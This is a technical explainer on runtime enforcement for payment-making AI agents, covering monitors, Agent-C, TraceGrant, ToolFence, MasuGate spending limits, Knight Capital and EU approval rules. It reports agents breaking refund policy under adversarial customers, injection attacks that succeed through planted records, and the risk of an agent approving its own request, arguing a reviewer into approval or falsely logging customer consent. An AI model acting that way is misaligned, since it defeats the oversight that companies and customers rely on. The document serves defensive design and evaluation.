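The trace with the early approval contains the same four events, so a test that only checks whether each event happened would allow the payment. The rule blocks it because the manager approved the payment before anyone had verified the account. The manager can review the request again, now knowing that the account is genuine, and give a new approval. The agent's next request would then satisfy the rule.

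In the trace with the late change, the employee and the manager both acted correctly on the facts they had. Paying account 4471 would now rely on stale authorization, because the supplier's record lists account 9026 instead. The change might be a correction or another fraud. Either way, an employee has to verify account 9026, and a manager has to approve a payment to it.

For payments of $5,000 or less, the company could drop the approval from the formula and keep the verification. When it introduces the rule, it would also have to record a verification for every account it already trusts. Otherwise, the rule would block the $84 electricity payment, because the trace would contain no verification of an account that has been in use for six years.

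The agent produces only the last of the four events. The supplier database should report changes, and the systems that the employee and manager use should report verifications and approvals. As with the verified list, the agent must not be able to write these entries.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce by stopping

Some monitors watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite point and which nothing that happens later can repair. For example, if an agent must verify an account before paying it, an employee who phones the supplier after the payment doesn't undo the violation. Basin (2012) gives the example of history-based access control, which uses earlier actions to decide whether to allow a new one.

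An enforcement point usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue. Schneider's result still applies because he treats replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as much the same as stopping the program.

The company can add monitors one at a time, because several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together. A monitor that refuses every call never breaks a safety property, so a test of ordering rules has to report how much legitimate work the agent completes as well as how often it follows the rules.

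Schneider's monitor cannot enforce some policies, because no single trace shows whether the agent complied. Suppose the company doesn't want an agent's knowledge of salaries to influence the prices it offers suppliers. Detecting that influence requires knowing what the agent would have offered if the salaries had been different, and the monitor has access only to what the agent did. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding an agent that has read the payroll from negotiating prices, but this would also block harmless negotiations.

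### Why a duty needs a deadline and a remedy

A duty to act afterwards, by contrast, can be definitely broken only if it has a deadline. Without one, an agent that must notify the supplier after paying a changed account could always still send the notice later. Schneider makes this point about the availability of computer resources, where a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever becomes a safety property only if it limits the wait to a fixed number of seconds.

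If the rule sets a 24-hour deadline, the monitor can detect when the agent misses it. The monitor still can't prevent the violation by refusing a call, because the agent breaks the rule by doing nothing. Stopping the agent then wouldn't send the notice or recover the money.

A more capable monitor can sometimes perform a required action itself. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can insert actions into a program's sequence or suppress actions without stopping the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) calls these monitors edit automata and proves that they can enforce every safety property that a monitor that can only stop the program can, along with some rules that require something to happen eventually.

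For the supplier notice, an edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent requests the notice and then release both, or it could let the payment through and send a standard notice itself. Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be transparent, meaning that it must not change the effect of a sequence that already complies.

These methods have limits in practice. In the mathematical model, the program's intended actions don't depend on outside replies, but a real agent may need the bank's confirmation before it can write the notice. If the monitor held the payment until the agent wrote the notice, neither would ever happen. Some required actions are also beyond the monitor. It can send a standard email, but it can't phone the supplier or make a manager review a payment.

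The company should therefore specify what happens if the agent misses the deadline. The enforcement point could alert a named employee and refuse further payments to that supplier until someone sends the notice. A monitor can enforce this refusal because it is a prior-step rule. The refusal gives people a reason to send the notice but can't guarantee that they will.

### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, enforces ordering rules while a language model is choosing its next call. Developers write the rules in a small language with five main predicates:

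- `Before` requires an earlier call whenever the agent makes a particular call.
- `After` requires a later call.
- `Seq` requires two calls to happen in a given order.
- `Forall` sets a condition that every call to a tool must meet.
- `Exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition.

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to current facts in a tool's database. In the camera example, the agent may look up an order only after it has found the customer's ID from an email address, and only if that ID matches the order's owner. A rule that required only the earlier lookup would let a customer identify himself truthfully and then ask about somebody else's order.

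The language has no "since" operator, and each ordering predicate relates only two calls. To express the invoice rule, the company could give each version of a supplier's details a number. If the verification step returned the version that the employee checked, the rule could compare it with the current version:

```
Before(pay(supplier = s1), True,
       f:verify(supplier = s2),
       s1 == s2 && output(f) == state(details_version(s1)))
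```

Any change after the verification would raise the current version number, so the rule would block the payment. The payment policy would still have to check that the money was going to the account on file.

Agent-C checks each proposed call as follows:

1. It looks up the current facts that the rules need.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
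3. It asks a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, whether the agent could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If the solver answers yes, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

Agent-C can allow a call that creates a duty because the solver checks possible continuations. For example, a rule might require the agent to close every file it opens. When the agent opens a file, the call runs because the solver finds that the agent could still close the file later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. Agent-C can therefore report an unfulfilled duty but can't ensure that the agent fulfils it. The proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without this error.

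When Agent-C refuses a call from an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are available, it can go back to the start of the call and steer the model away from repeating it. With a commercial model behind an API, it has to resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the model receives at its next step. In tests with the small open model Qwen3-8B, going back used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than resending the prompt. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.

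### What the Agent-C tests found

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks that simulate customer service, with a language model playing the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer tried to get the agent to break the policy. The unrestricted agents had the same tools but no external check.

Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy throughout. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised it from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, so the rates without Agent-C are weak evidence of how often newer models would break the same rules.

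The table shows the results on ordinary tasks. "Utility" is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
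| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, average utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These averages don't follow from the detailed results, which are more reliable.

Software that refuses every call that breaks its rules should produce perfect conformance, so the utility results are more informative. They suggest that the models often found a permitted way to finish the task after a refusal. However, the gains are small, and the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks is less than one task in 50. Some of the improvement may also come from the definition of utility, since an agent got no credit for completing a task by breaking the policy.

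Agent-C made a larger difference on the adversarial tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 23.5% of the retail tasks and carried out the customer's harmful goal in 5 of 17 (29.4%). In one case, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its prompt prohibited this. GPT-5 carried out the harmful goal in 3.9% of the retail tasks without Agent-C, and neither model did so with it.

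Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with other checks only on open models. The table gives their results on ordinary tasks for the largest of these models, Qwen3-32B. AgentSpec is an earlier system in which developers write rules that certain events trigger.

| Check | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
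| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard made the agent much more compliant on retail tasks but stopped it from completing most of them. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline utility. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. Agent-C slowed ordinary tasks, which took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent.

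The guarantee covers only the rules that developers write. The shop's policy allowed refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the published rule for gift cards checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checked who owned the card, Agent-C could allow a refund to a stranger's gift card and still report full conformance. A rule that requires the agent to find a customer by email address ensures that the lookup happens, but not that the person asking owns the address.

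The trace can also contain false information. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record the customer's approval. If the model called this tool when the customer had not agreed, the trace would still satisfy a rule that requires confirmation. The system also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a check, which may not hold when several agents share an account.

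Writing the rules takes expertise. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with the model-written rules as with the handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy and one small model. Yu and colleagues found defects in model-written rules, so a person should still review them before a company relies on them.

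### Permission tied to evidence and task stage

In Agent-C, developers write rules that apply to every task. Two newer systems create permissions for each task from the user's request, then grant each permission only when the task reaches the right stage.

In *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the request into a contract before the agent reads anything from outside. The contract states what the agent may do, what it must do, where it may get important values such as account numbers, and how to tell that each step has succeeded. Ordinary software checks the contract's structure and then enforces the contract.

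Each required step begins as pending and becomes active when the system has verified the steps it depends on. For the invoice, the payment would stay pending until the system had evidence that an employee had confirmed the account. The system would then issue a single-use certificate for a payment with exact arguments. If the payment failed, the agent would need a new certificate to try again.

TraceGrant also catches unfinished duties. When an agent claims that a task is complete, TraceGrant rejects the claim until it has verified every required step. This check would reveal that nobody had notified the supplier, but it wouldn't send the notice.

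Liao and colleagues tested the enforcement software by giving it 82 improper calls directly, without first tricking a model into making them. TraceGrant rejected all 82. With its checks on individual calls switched off, it rejected only 11.8% of the out-of-order calls and none of the repeated ones.

In a separate test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, agents that had only a plan in ordinary language moved on to a step too early in 10.8% of runs. The rate was 2.4% when agents could see the structured contract but the software didn't enforce it, and zero when the software did enforce it. So the contract probably prevents many ordering mistakes by helping the model plan, and enforcement prevents the rest. When there was no attack, the full system completed 80.7% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for an undefended agent.

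*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) represents a task's progress as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only when the required tokens are in place. One token records the current stage of the task. Others represent permissions, each covering specific arguments and a limited number of uses. Before a payment, the software checks that the task has reached the payment stage, the account number comes from a permitted source and the permission has a use left. It reserves that use before sending the payment, so the agent can't make two payments with it.

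The researchers measured how many unauthorised calls got through as they added each check. The proportions below are for AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Checks in place | Unauthorised calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Correct tool | 89.3% |
| Correct tool and source | 84.5% |
| Correct tool, source and stage | 45.2% |
| Correct tool, source and stage, with a use remaining | 6.0% |

None of these checks rejected a legitimate call. The table shows that checking the tool and source misses repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage, but it doesn't show how common such calls are in practice. Li and colleagues deliberately added both kinds to the test, and these calls made up most of the unauthorised calls across their two benchmarks.

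All the unauthorised calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". ToolFence accepted the account because it came from the user. The fraudulent invoice poses a similar problem. Liao and colleagues state that TraceGrant's guarantee assumes its evidence is authentic. If a contract allowed the agent to take the account number from the invoice, a false number could pass even if the system carefully checked the order of the steps.

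ToolFence did worse against attacks that unfold over a long task. These attacks succeeded in 29.4% of tests with the model Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama3.3-70B, down from 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread false information across several records so that a harmful action looks like a normal next step. ToolFence also lets a language model grant permissions missing from the original plan, and this model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

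| | Agent-C | TraceGrant | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Developers write them for all tasks | A language model derives a contract from each request | A language model derives permissions from each request and the operator's rules |
| What permits the next step | A trace that satisfies every rule | Verified earlier steps and approved evidence | The right stage, source and arguments, and a remaining use |
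| Changes during the task | The rules stay fixed | The contract stays fixed | A reviewing model can add permissions |
| Duty to act afterwards | Reports an error if the duty is unfulfilled at the end | Rejects the claim that the task is complete | No separate mechanism for duties |

The clerk's request, "pay the invoices due this week", doesn't mention phoning suppliers, so a contract derived only from that request might not include the call. The company should write the verification rule itself and apply it to every payment, whatever the clerk asks for. A system such as TraceGrant could then add narrower limits for the task, such as which invoices the agent may pay that week.

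## Spending limits shared by many actions and agents

Suppose the company limits its agent to $1,000 per transfer and $2,500 per day. If the agent makes three $900 transfers in one day, each is under the per-transfer limit, but the $2,700 total exceeds the daily limit. Reaching a forbidden total through several permitted payments is called splitting. A fraudster might persuade an agent to do this deliberately, but an agent can also exceed the daily limit by paying three genuine invoices on the same day.

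A check that uses only the current request cannot enforce the daily limit. If the three requests are identical, the check must either allow them all or reject them all, but only the first two transfers, which total $1,800, should go through. Enforcing the limit also requires the amount the agent has already spent that day, which is part of the policy state. Other rules depend on stock levels, cloud quotas or pending approvals.

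The enforcement point therefore needs a running total, and the company has to decide whose spending it covers. If every agent has its own total, an agent can exceed the limit by passing payments to helper agents, so the total should cover all agents that spend from the same budget. A daily limit that resets at midnight also lets an agent spend $2,500 at 11:55 pm and another $2,500 ten minutes later. A rolling limit, which counts the previous 24 hours, would block the second batch.

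### Two agents and one budget

A running total can still fail to enforce a spending limit when agents act at the same time. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. If both requests are checked before either transfer is added to the total, both are approved and the team spends 11 credits.

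| Step | Event | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system checks agent A's request, finds that 9 + 1 = 10, and allows it | 9 |
| 2 | The system checks agent B's request, finds that 9 + 1 = 10, and allows it | 9 |
| 3 | Agent A's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | Agent B's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the system made them, but step 4 relies on stale authorization because agent A's transfer used up the credit that justified agent B's permission. The transfers come from different accounts and conflict only through the shared budget, so a database that looks only for two operations changing the same account would miss the conflict.

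Peng and Wu call the property that rules this out "policy-state serializability". Even when actions overlap, the outcome must be one that the system could have reached by handling them one at a time, checking each against the facts immediately before it took effect. A refused action must change nothing, and if one action finished before another began, it must come first in the order. In the example, whichever transfer goes first brings the total to 10, and the system then has to refuse the other, so the total cannot reach 11.

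### Four remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One global lock | The system handles one action at a time, from check to payment | Teams with separate budgets wait for each other |
| Database transaction | The database reads the total, checks the limit and records the payment as a single step | It covers only what is in that database |
| Reservation | The system sets the money aside before paying, then marks it as spent or releases it | A stalled payment ties up money |
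| Fresh check at execution | The system rereads the total just before paying | Another agent can still spend the money between the check and the payment |

Database transactions work well when the budget and the payment records share a database. But developers often write the spending rule into the code that makes the payment, so changing the rule means changing sensitive code. Peng and Wu built MasuGate to separate the two. Policy authors write the rules in a small language, and tool providers declare which shared facts their tools read or change. MasuGate then runs two actions one at a time only if they depend on the same facts, such as one team's budget. Five sample rule changes required editing 4 lines of payment code and declarations with MasuGate, compared with 22 lines of payment code when the rule was part of that code.

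When a payment goes through an outside bank, which can't take part in the company's database transaction, the enforcement point can reserve the money first. Before sending $900, it deducts that amount from the money available to other agents. If the bank rejects the payment, the enforcement point puts the $900 back. It has to check the available money and deduct the $900 in a single step, or two agents could reserve the same money.

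Checking the budget again before payment shortens the gap between decision and payment but doesn't close it. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) explains that the system carrying out the action must confirm, in the same step, that the relevant facts haven't changed. It can do this for its own records by comparing version numbers. But if the budget is in another system, a change to the budget may not affect those numbers, so the first system must also check the budget's version or an equivalent, such as a reservation. If it can't, the paper recommends refusing irreversible actions.

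A system can also combine the two methods. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), each reservation permits one exact action, once. The system cancels the reservation if the policy or a relevant fact changes before the action goes through.

### When a person takes an hour to approve

Human approval can lengthen the gap from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the team has again spent 9 of its 10 credits, and agent A's request for 1 credit needs a manager's approval. While the manager is deciding, agent B spends the last credit. The manager then approves agent A's request, unaware that the budget is spent. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

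If the system treats the approval as final, the team exceeds its limit. If the system checks the limit again before paying, the team stays within budget, but the system refuses a payment the manager has approved. If the system instead reserves the credit as soon as agent A asks, it refuses agent B's request, and the approved payment can go through.

Reserving part of the budget when an agent requests a payment favours whichever agent asked first, even if another payment is more urgent. An agent that submits many requests could also reserve the whole budget while its requests await approval. Reservations for pending approvals should expire, and the company should limit how much one agent can reserve.

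### What the MasuGate experiments found

Peng and Wu tested a prototype that kept all the shared facts in one PostgreSQL database. In the first test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that could cover 50. They averaged their results over five runs.

| Method | Transfers made |
|---|---|
| Check, then pay, with no coordination | 79.4 |
| Cedar, a policy engine, using a total supplied with each request | 80.8 |
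| One global lock | 50 |
| A transaction written for this one rule | 50 |
| MasuGate with transactions | 50 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 50 |

Cedar applied the rule correctly to the totals it received, but some of those totals were out of date by the time the transfers went through. A company could make the same mistake with any policy engine.

The effect of coordination on speed depended on how long each action took. In a test with 16 separate budgets, the global lock was slightly faster than MasuGate when the protected step involved no extra work. When each action took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate with transactions completed 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 for the global lock.

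To test delayed approval, Peng and Wu held one transfer for a person to approve while they attempted 16 transfers from other budgets and one that competed for the same budget.

| Method | Unrelated transfers made during the wait | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Global lock, held throughout | 0 of 16 | Made |
| Global lock, released and followed by a fresh check | 16 of 16 | Refused |
| MasuGate with a fresh check | 16 of 16 | Refused |
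| MasuGate with a hold on the shared budget | 16 of 16 | Made, after the competitor waited |
| MasuGate with a reservation | 16 of 16 | Made, with the competitor refused at once |

Reservations did best here, but they slowed down in a larger test. With 64 teams and a one-second approval delay, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers went through during the delay when the system used reservations. With fresh checks, 18.0% went through, but the checks caused the system to refuse every transfer waiting for approval. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queues and database work in their prototype.

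The last experiment simulated 256 purchases by agents that shared team budgets and stock. It followed a script and used no AI model. Timed delays stood in for the agents' reasoning and the manager's review. The comparison systems were Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, another agent control system.

| System | Purchases made | Purchases that were still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
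| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate with transactions | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit successfully enforced limits only where it checked the limit and charged the purchase against it in one step. Its built-in cost guard does this for each agent's daily budget, and no agent exceeded that budget in any run. The toolkit checked team budgets and stock separately, before the purchase went through, and in every run one team and one item exceeded their limits.

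These experiments don't show how often agents would collide in a real company, because Peng and Wu directed half the purchases at busy teams and items to cause conflicts. They also decided how to connect the rival systems to the database, and a careful developer could connect them more safely. MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to the shared facts goes through it. An employee who pays with a company card, for example, could use up the budget without MasuGate recording the purchase.

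### A precedent from stock trading

Stockbrokers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed, because trading software can send thousands of small orders in seconds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which binds brokers with access to US securities markets. The rule doesn't cover an agent that pays invoices, but it is an example of a regulator making an aggregate limit a legal duty.

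The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. They must also catch orders that appear mistaken or duplicated. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these safeguards, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks that another broker is better placed to make. It must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

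In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explains that brokers should count each order against the limit when they send it, without waiting for the trade to happen. This works like a reservation. A broker may count only part of an order's value if a sound model shows that the order might not be filled.

The SEC requires brokers to control the limits directly because a customer that ran its own checks would be "policing itself". A broker may buy its software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker may decide to change the limits. By the same reasoning, an agent should not be able to raise its own spending limit.

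### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a large US broker whose automated router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

The router contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped this function once it filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, they activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working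 counter.

Knight Capital's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. These orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of each order would probably not have prevented the loss.

Knight had spending limits, but it hadn't connected them to the router. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Other limits didn't count orders that Knight had sent but the markets hadn't yet filled. The main monitoring tool showed trades only after they happened and didn't display the limits, so somebody had to know the limits and notice when an account exceeded them.

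Employees also missed a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't act on them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which still contained the old function.

The Market Access Rule already applied to Knight. In its reviews, the firm had confirmed that existing controls worked as intended but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, because of a drafting error, its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found this inadequate because having processes doesn't mean the controls comply.

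Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first enforcement action under the rule. The certificate and reviews were poor substitutes for directly testing whether the router stopped at its limit. A company could test its payment agents by setting a $100 limit in a test account, having two agents request $60 at the same moment, and checking that exactly one payment goes through.

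### Limits that span several firms

Brokers struggle to add up exposure across systems even within one firm. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms in its list of findings, *Market Access Rule*, for relying on several separate control systems and failing to consider them together. Adding up exposure is harder when the payments go through different companies.

Suppose the company's agents can pay through two banks and a digital wallet, and the $2,500 daily limit covers all three. Each provider sees only its own payments. The simplest solution is to divide the limit among them. The SEC allows brokers to do this, for example by dividing a $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five markets. But the broker can't then raise the limit at one market to use what is left at another. If the company divided its $2,500 equally, each provider's limit would be about $833,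 so all three would refuse a $900 payment even if the agents had spent nothing else that day.

The company could instead send every payment through its own gateway, which would reserve the money before contacting a provider. This works only if the agents have no other way to spend. A subscription that charges a stored card each month would use the same budget without passing through the gateway.

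Alternatively, the providers could check a shared total themselves, perhaps through the services in EMVCo's draft framework for card payments. The shared service would have to let a bank reserve money as well as look up the total, and each bank would have to refuse payments without a valid reservation. Otherwise, two banks could both see that $900 remained and each make a $900 payment.

It is also unclear what to do with reserved money if a bank's reply never arrives. Releasing it could let the agents exceed the limit, while keeping it reserved could block legitimate payments. Peng and Wu suggest holding the money until the company learns what happened, but leave designing and testing such a system to future work. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* likewise doesn't solve the case where an action succeeds at one company and fails at another, as when an agent books a flight but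 not the hotel.

For now, the company can enforce the shared limit at its own gateway and ask each provider to enforce a separate daily cap as a backup. If each of the three providers set its cap at $2,500, agents that bypassed the gateway could spend up to $7,500 a day. Lower caps would reduce the possible loss but block more legitimate payments.

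## What a human approval must cover

Reserving $8,400 keeps the money available while a manager decides whether to approve the payment to the supplier's new account. That decision protects the company only if the manager knows exactly what the agent is about to do and the agent can't use the approval for anything else. A button labeled "Allow `create_payment`?" doesn't show the payment's details or limit the approval to that payment.

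### The contents of a valid approval

An approval should cover one exact action and come from a person entitled to approve it. For the invoice, that means:

| Element | Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The approval names the tool call and the invoice | The agent treats approval of a draft as permission to pay |
| Payee and account | It names the supplier and the account number | The agent pays a thief's account under the supplier's name |
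| Amount | It fixes the amount and currency | The agent misreads $8,400 as $84,000 |
| Display | Software that the agent can't alter shows the details | The manager reads one payment and approves another |
| Approver | Someone with authority over this amount logs in separately from the agent | The clerk exceeds the clerk's own limit, or the agent approves its own request |
| Time limit | The approval expires after, say, 30 minutes | The agent acts on a stale authorization |
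| Single use | The system marks the approval as used before it sends the payment | One approval pays for two transfers |

The approval screen should take the payment details from the API call held at the enforcement point, and the background from the company's records. Few managers know a supplier's account number by heart, so the screen should also show that the account changed this morning, who confirmed the change, and which phone number they used.

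The agent's summary is a poor substitute for the verified details. "Routine payment to a long-standing supplier" leaves out that the money is going to a new account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the coding agent Claude Code. The reviewer never receives the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively that the user had already approved an action. The same argument could mislead a busy manager. The approval screen should label any explanation from the agent and keep it apart from the verified details.

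Approving a plan isn't enough either. A manager might approve a plan to "pay the 14 invoices due this week, about $31,000 in total" before the agent has opened the invoice with the new account number. Plans do seem to get more scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a particular action. This doesn't prove that people catch more mistakes in plans, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A company could use plan approval to choose which invoices to pay and still have someone separately approve any payment that needs it.

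Approval should require a separate login because some agents control a browser. If the manager is already logged in to the approval system in that browser, the agent could approve its own request. The system should require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the manager's phone.

### Dynamic linking in EU law

EU law already requires much of this for ordinary online payments. Under strong customer authentication, payers must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which binds banks and other payment providers, adds a requirement called dynamic linking for remote payments:

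1. The provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The payer authenticates, which generates a code specific to that amount and payee.
3. The provider accepts the code once, and only for the payment the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Suppose the manager approves a payment of €8,400 to the supplier's account ending in 4471. If the agent then asks the bank to send €8,450, or to pay someone else's account, the approval code no longer works. An ordinary login code would not stop either payment, because it shows only that somebody logged in.

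Providers must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering. When the payer approves on a phone, this includes running the approval software in a separate secure environment and checking that nobody has altered it. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, and the European Banking Authority, which drafts technical standards for EU banks, has clarified that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

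The rule for batches is looser. The code must be specific to the total and to the listed payees, but the regulation doesn't require it to fix each payee's share. An agent that altered a batch after approval could therefore move money from one payee to another without changing the total or the list of payees. A company that lets a manager approve an agent's payments in batches should make the approval cover each payee's amount.

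Dynamic linking doesn't establish that the account belongs to the supplier. A manager who believed the fraudulent invoice would generate a valid code for a payment to the thief, so someone still has to phone the supplier first. Banks may also skip strong authentication for payment systems built for businesses if regulators are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. The accounts-payable agent may well use such a system. The company should therefore have its own enforcement point compare each payment with the approval.

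### The new EU rules and absent customers

The EU is about to replace the law behind these requirements. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation in late October 2026, and that the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028 at the earliest.

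A compromise text of the regulation from the Council of the EU keeps dynamic linking to a specific amount and payee. It also requires strong authentication for several authority-changing actions, including raising a spending limit, changing contact details online and creating a tokenised payment instrument, such as a card credential for a phone.

Approval becomes difficult when the customer is absent. Someone who asks an agent to book "a suitable hotel" for up to €700 can't agree to an exact amount and payee before the agent has found the room. The requirements under the new rules depend on who initiates the payment.

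If the hotel initiates the payment without the customer's involvement, the customer doesn't have to authenticate at that moment. They must still have authenticated when setting up the hotel's mandate, if they did so remotely and the payment provider took part. The text also allows recurring bank transfers of varying amounts under an agreement between the payer and the payee, again with strong authentication at the start. Because the payee must be known when the agreement is made, this suits an electricity bill better than a booking for which no hotel has been chosen.

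If the agent places the payment order for the customer, the ordinary rule seems to apply, so the payment needs a code linked to its amount and payee unless an exemption applies. An AP2 open mandate that lists five hotels and a €700 limit would not be enough by itself, because it does not specify the exact amount or a single payee.

If an agent chooses a hotel room and starts the checkout, and the hotel then charges the card, it's unclear who initiated the payment. The hotel could say that it did, while the bank could reply that the customer was involved through the agent. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* raises the similar question of whether, under existing rules, the provider authenticates the customer or the agent's delegated authority. It suggests that customers might authenticate once when they authorise the agent, or put particular merchants on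 a trusted list. It says that whether this would satisfy regulators depends on the substance of the customer's consent as well as its form.

The European Banking Authority must draft detailed standards, including exemptions, within a year of the regulation's entry into force, and those standards could settle the matter. Until then, the cautious design is for the agent to hold the room and ask the customer to approve the exact payment.

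### How carefully people approve

All these requirements assume that the person reads the request. The best available figures on whether people do so come from Anthropic's coding agent. In an early account of its automated reviewer, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of requests, and by August 2026 it reported 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably safe.

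People also let agents act without asking more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure passes 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That approach makes sense for code that a programmer can restore, but interrupting an agent after it has made a bank transfer is too late.

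To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

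The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a manager guarding the company's money might do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

The 17% figure is more worrying for anyone designing an approval screen. If testers missed five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh, fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and asking less often wouldn't fix the problem by itself. The request also has to make the danger obvious. A warning such as "This account changed today" is easier to act on than a line of code or an unfamiliar account number.

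### What automated reviewers miss

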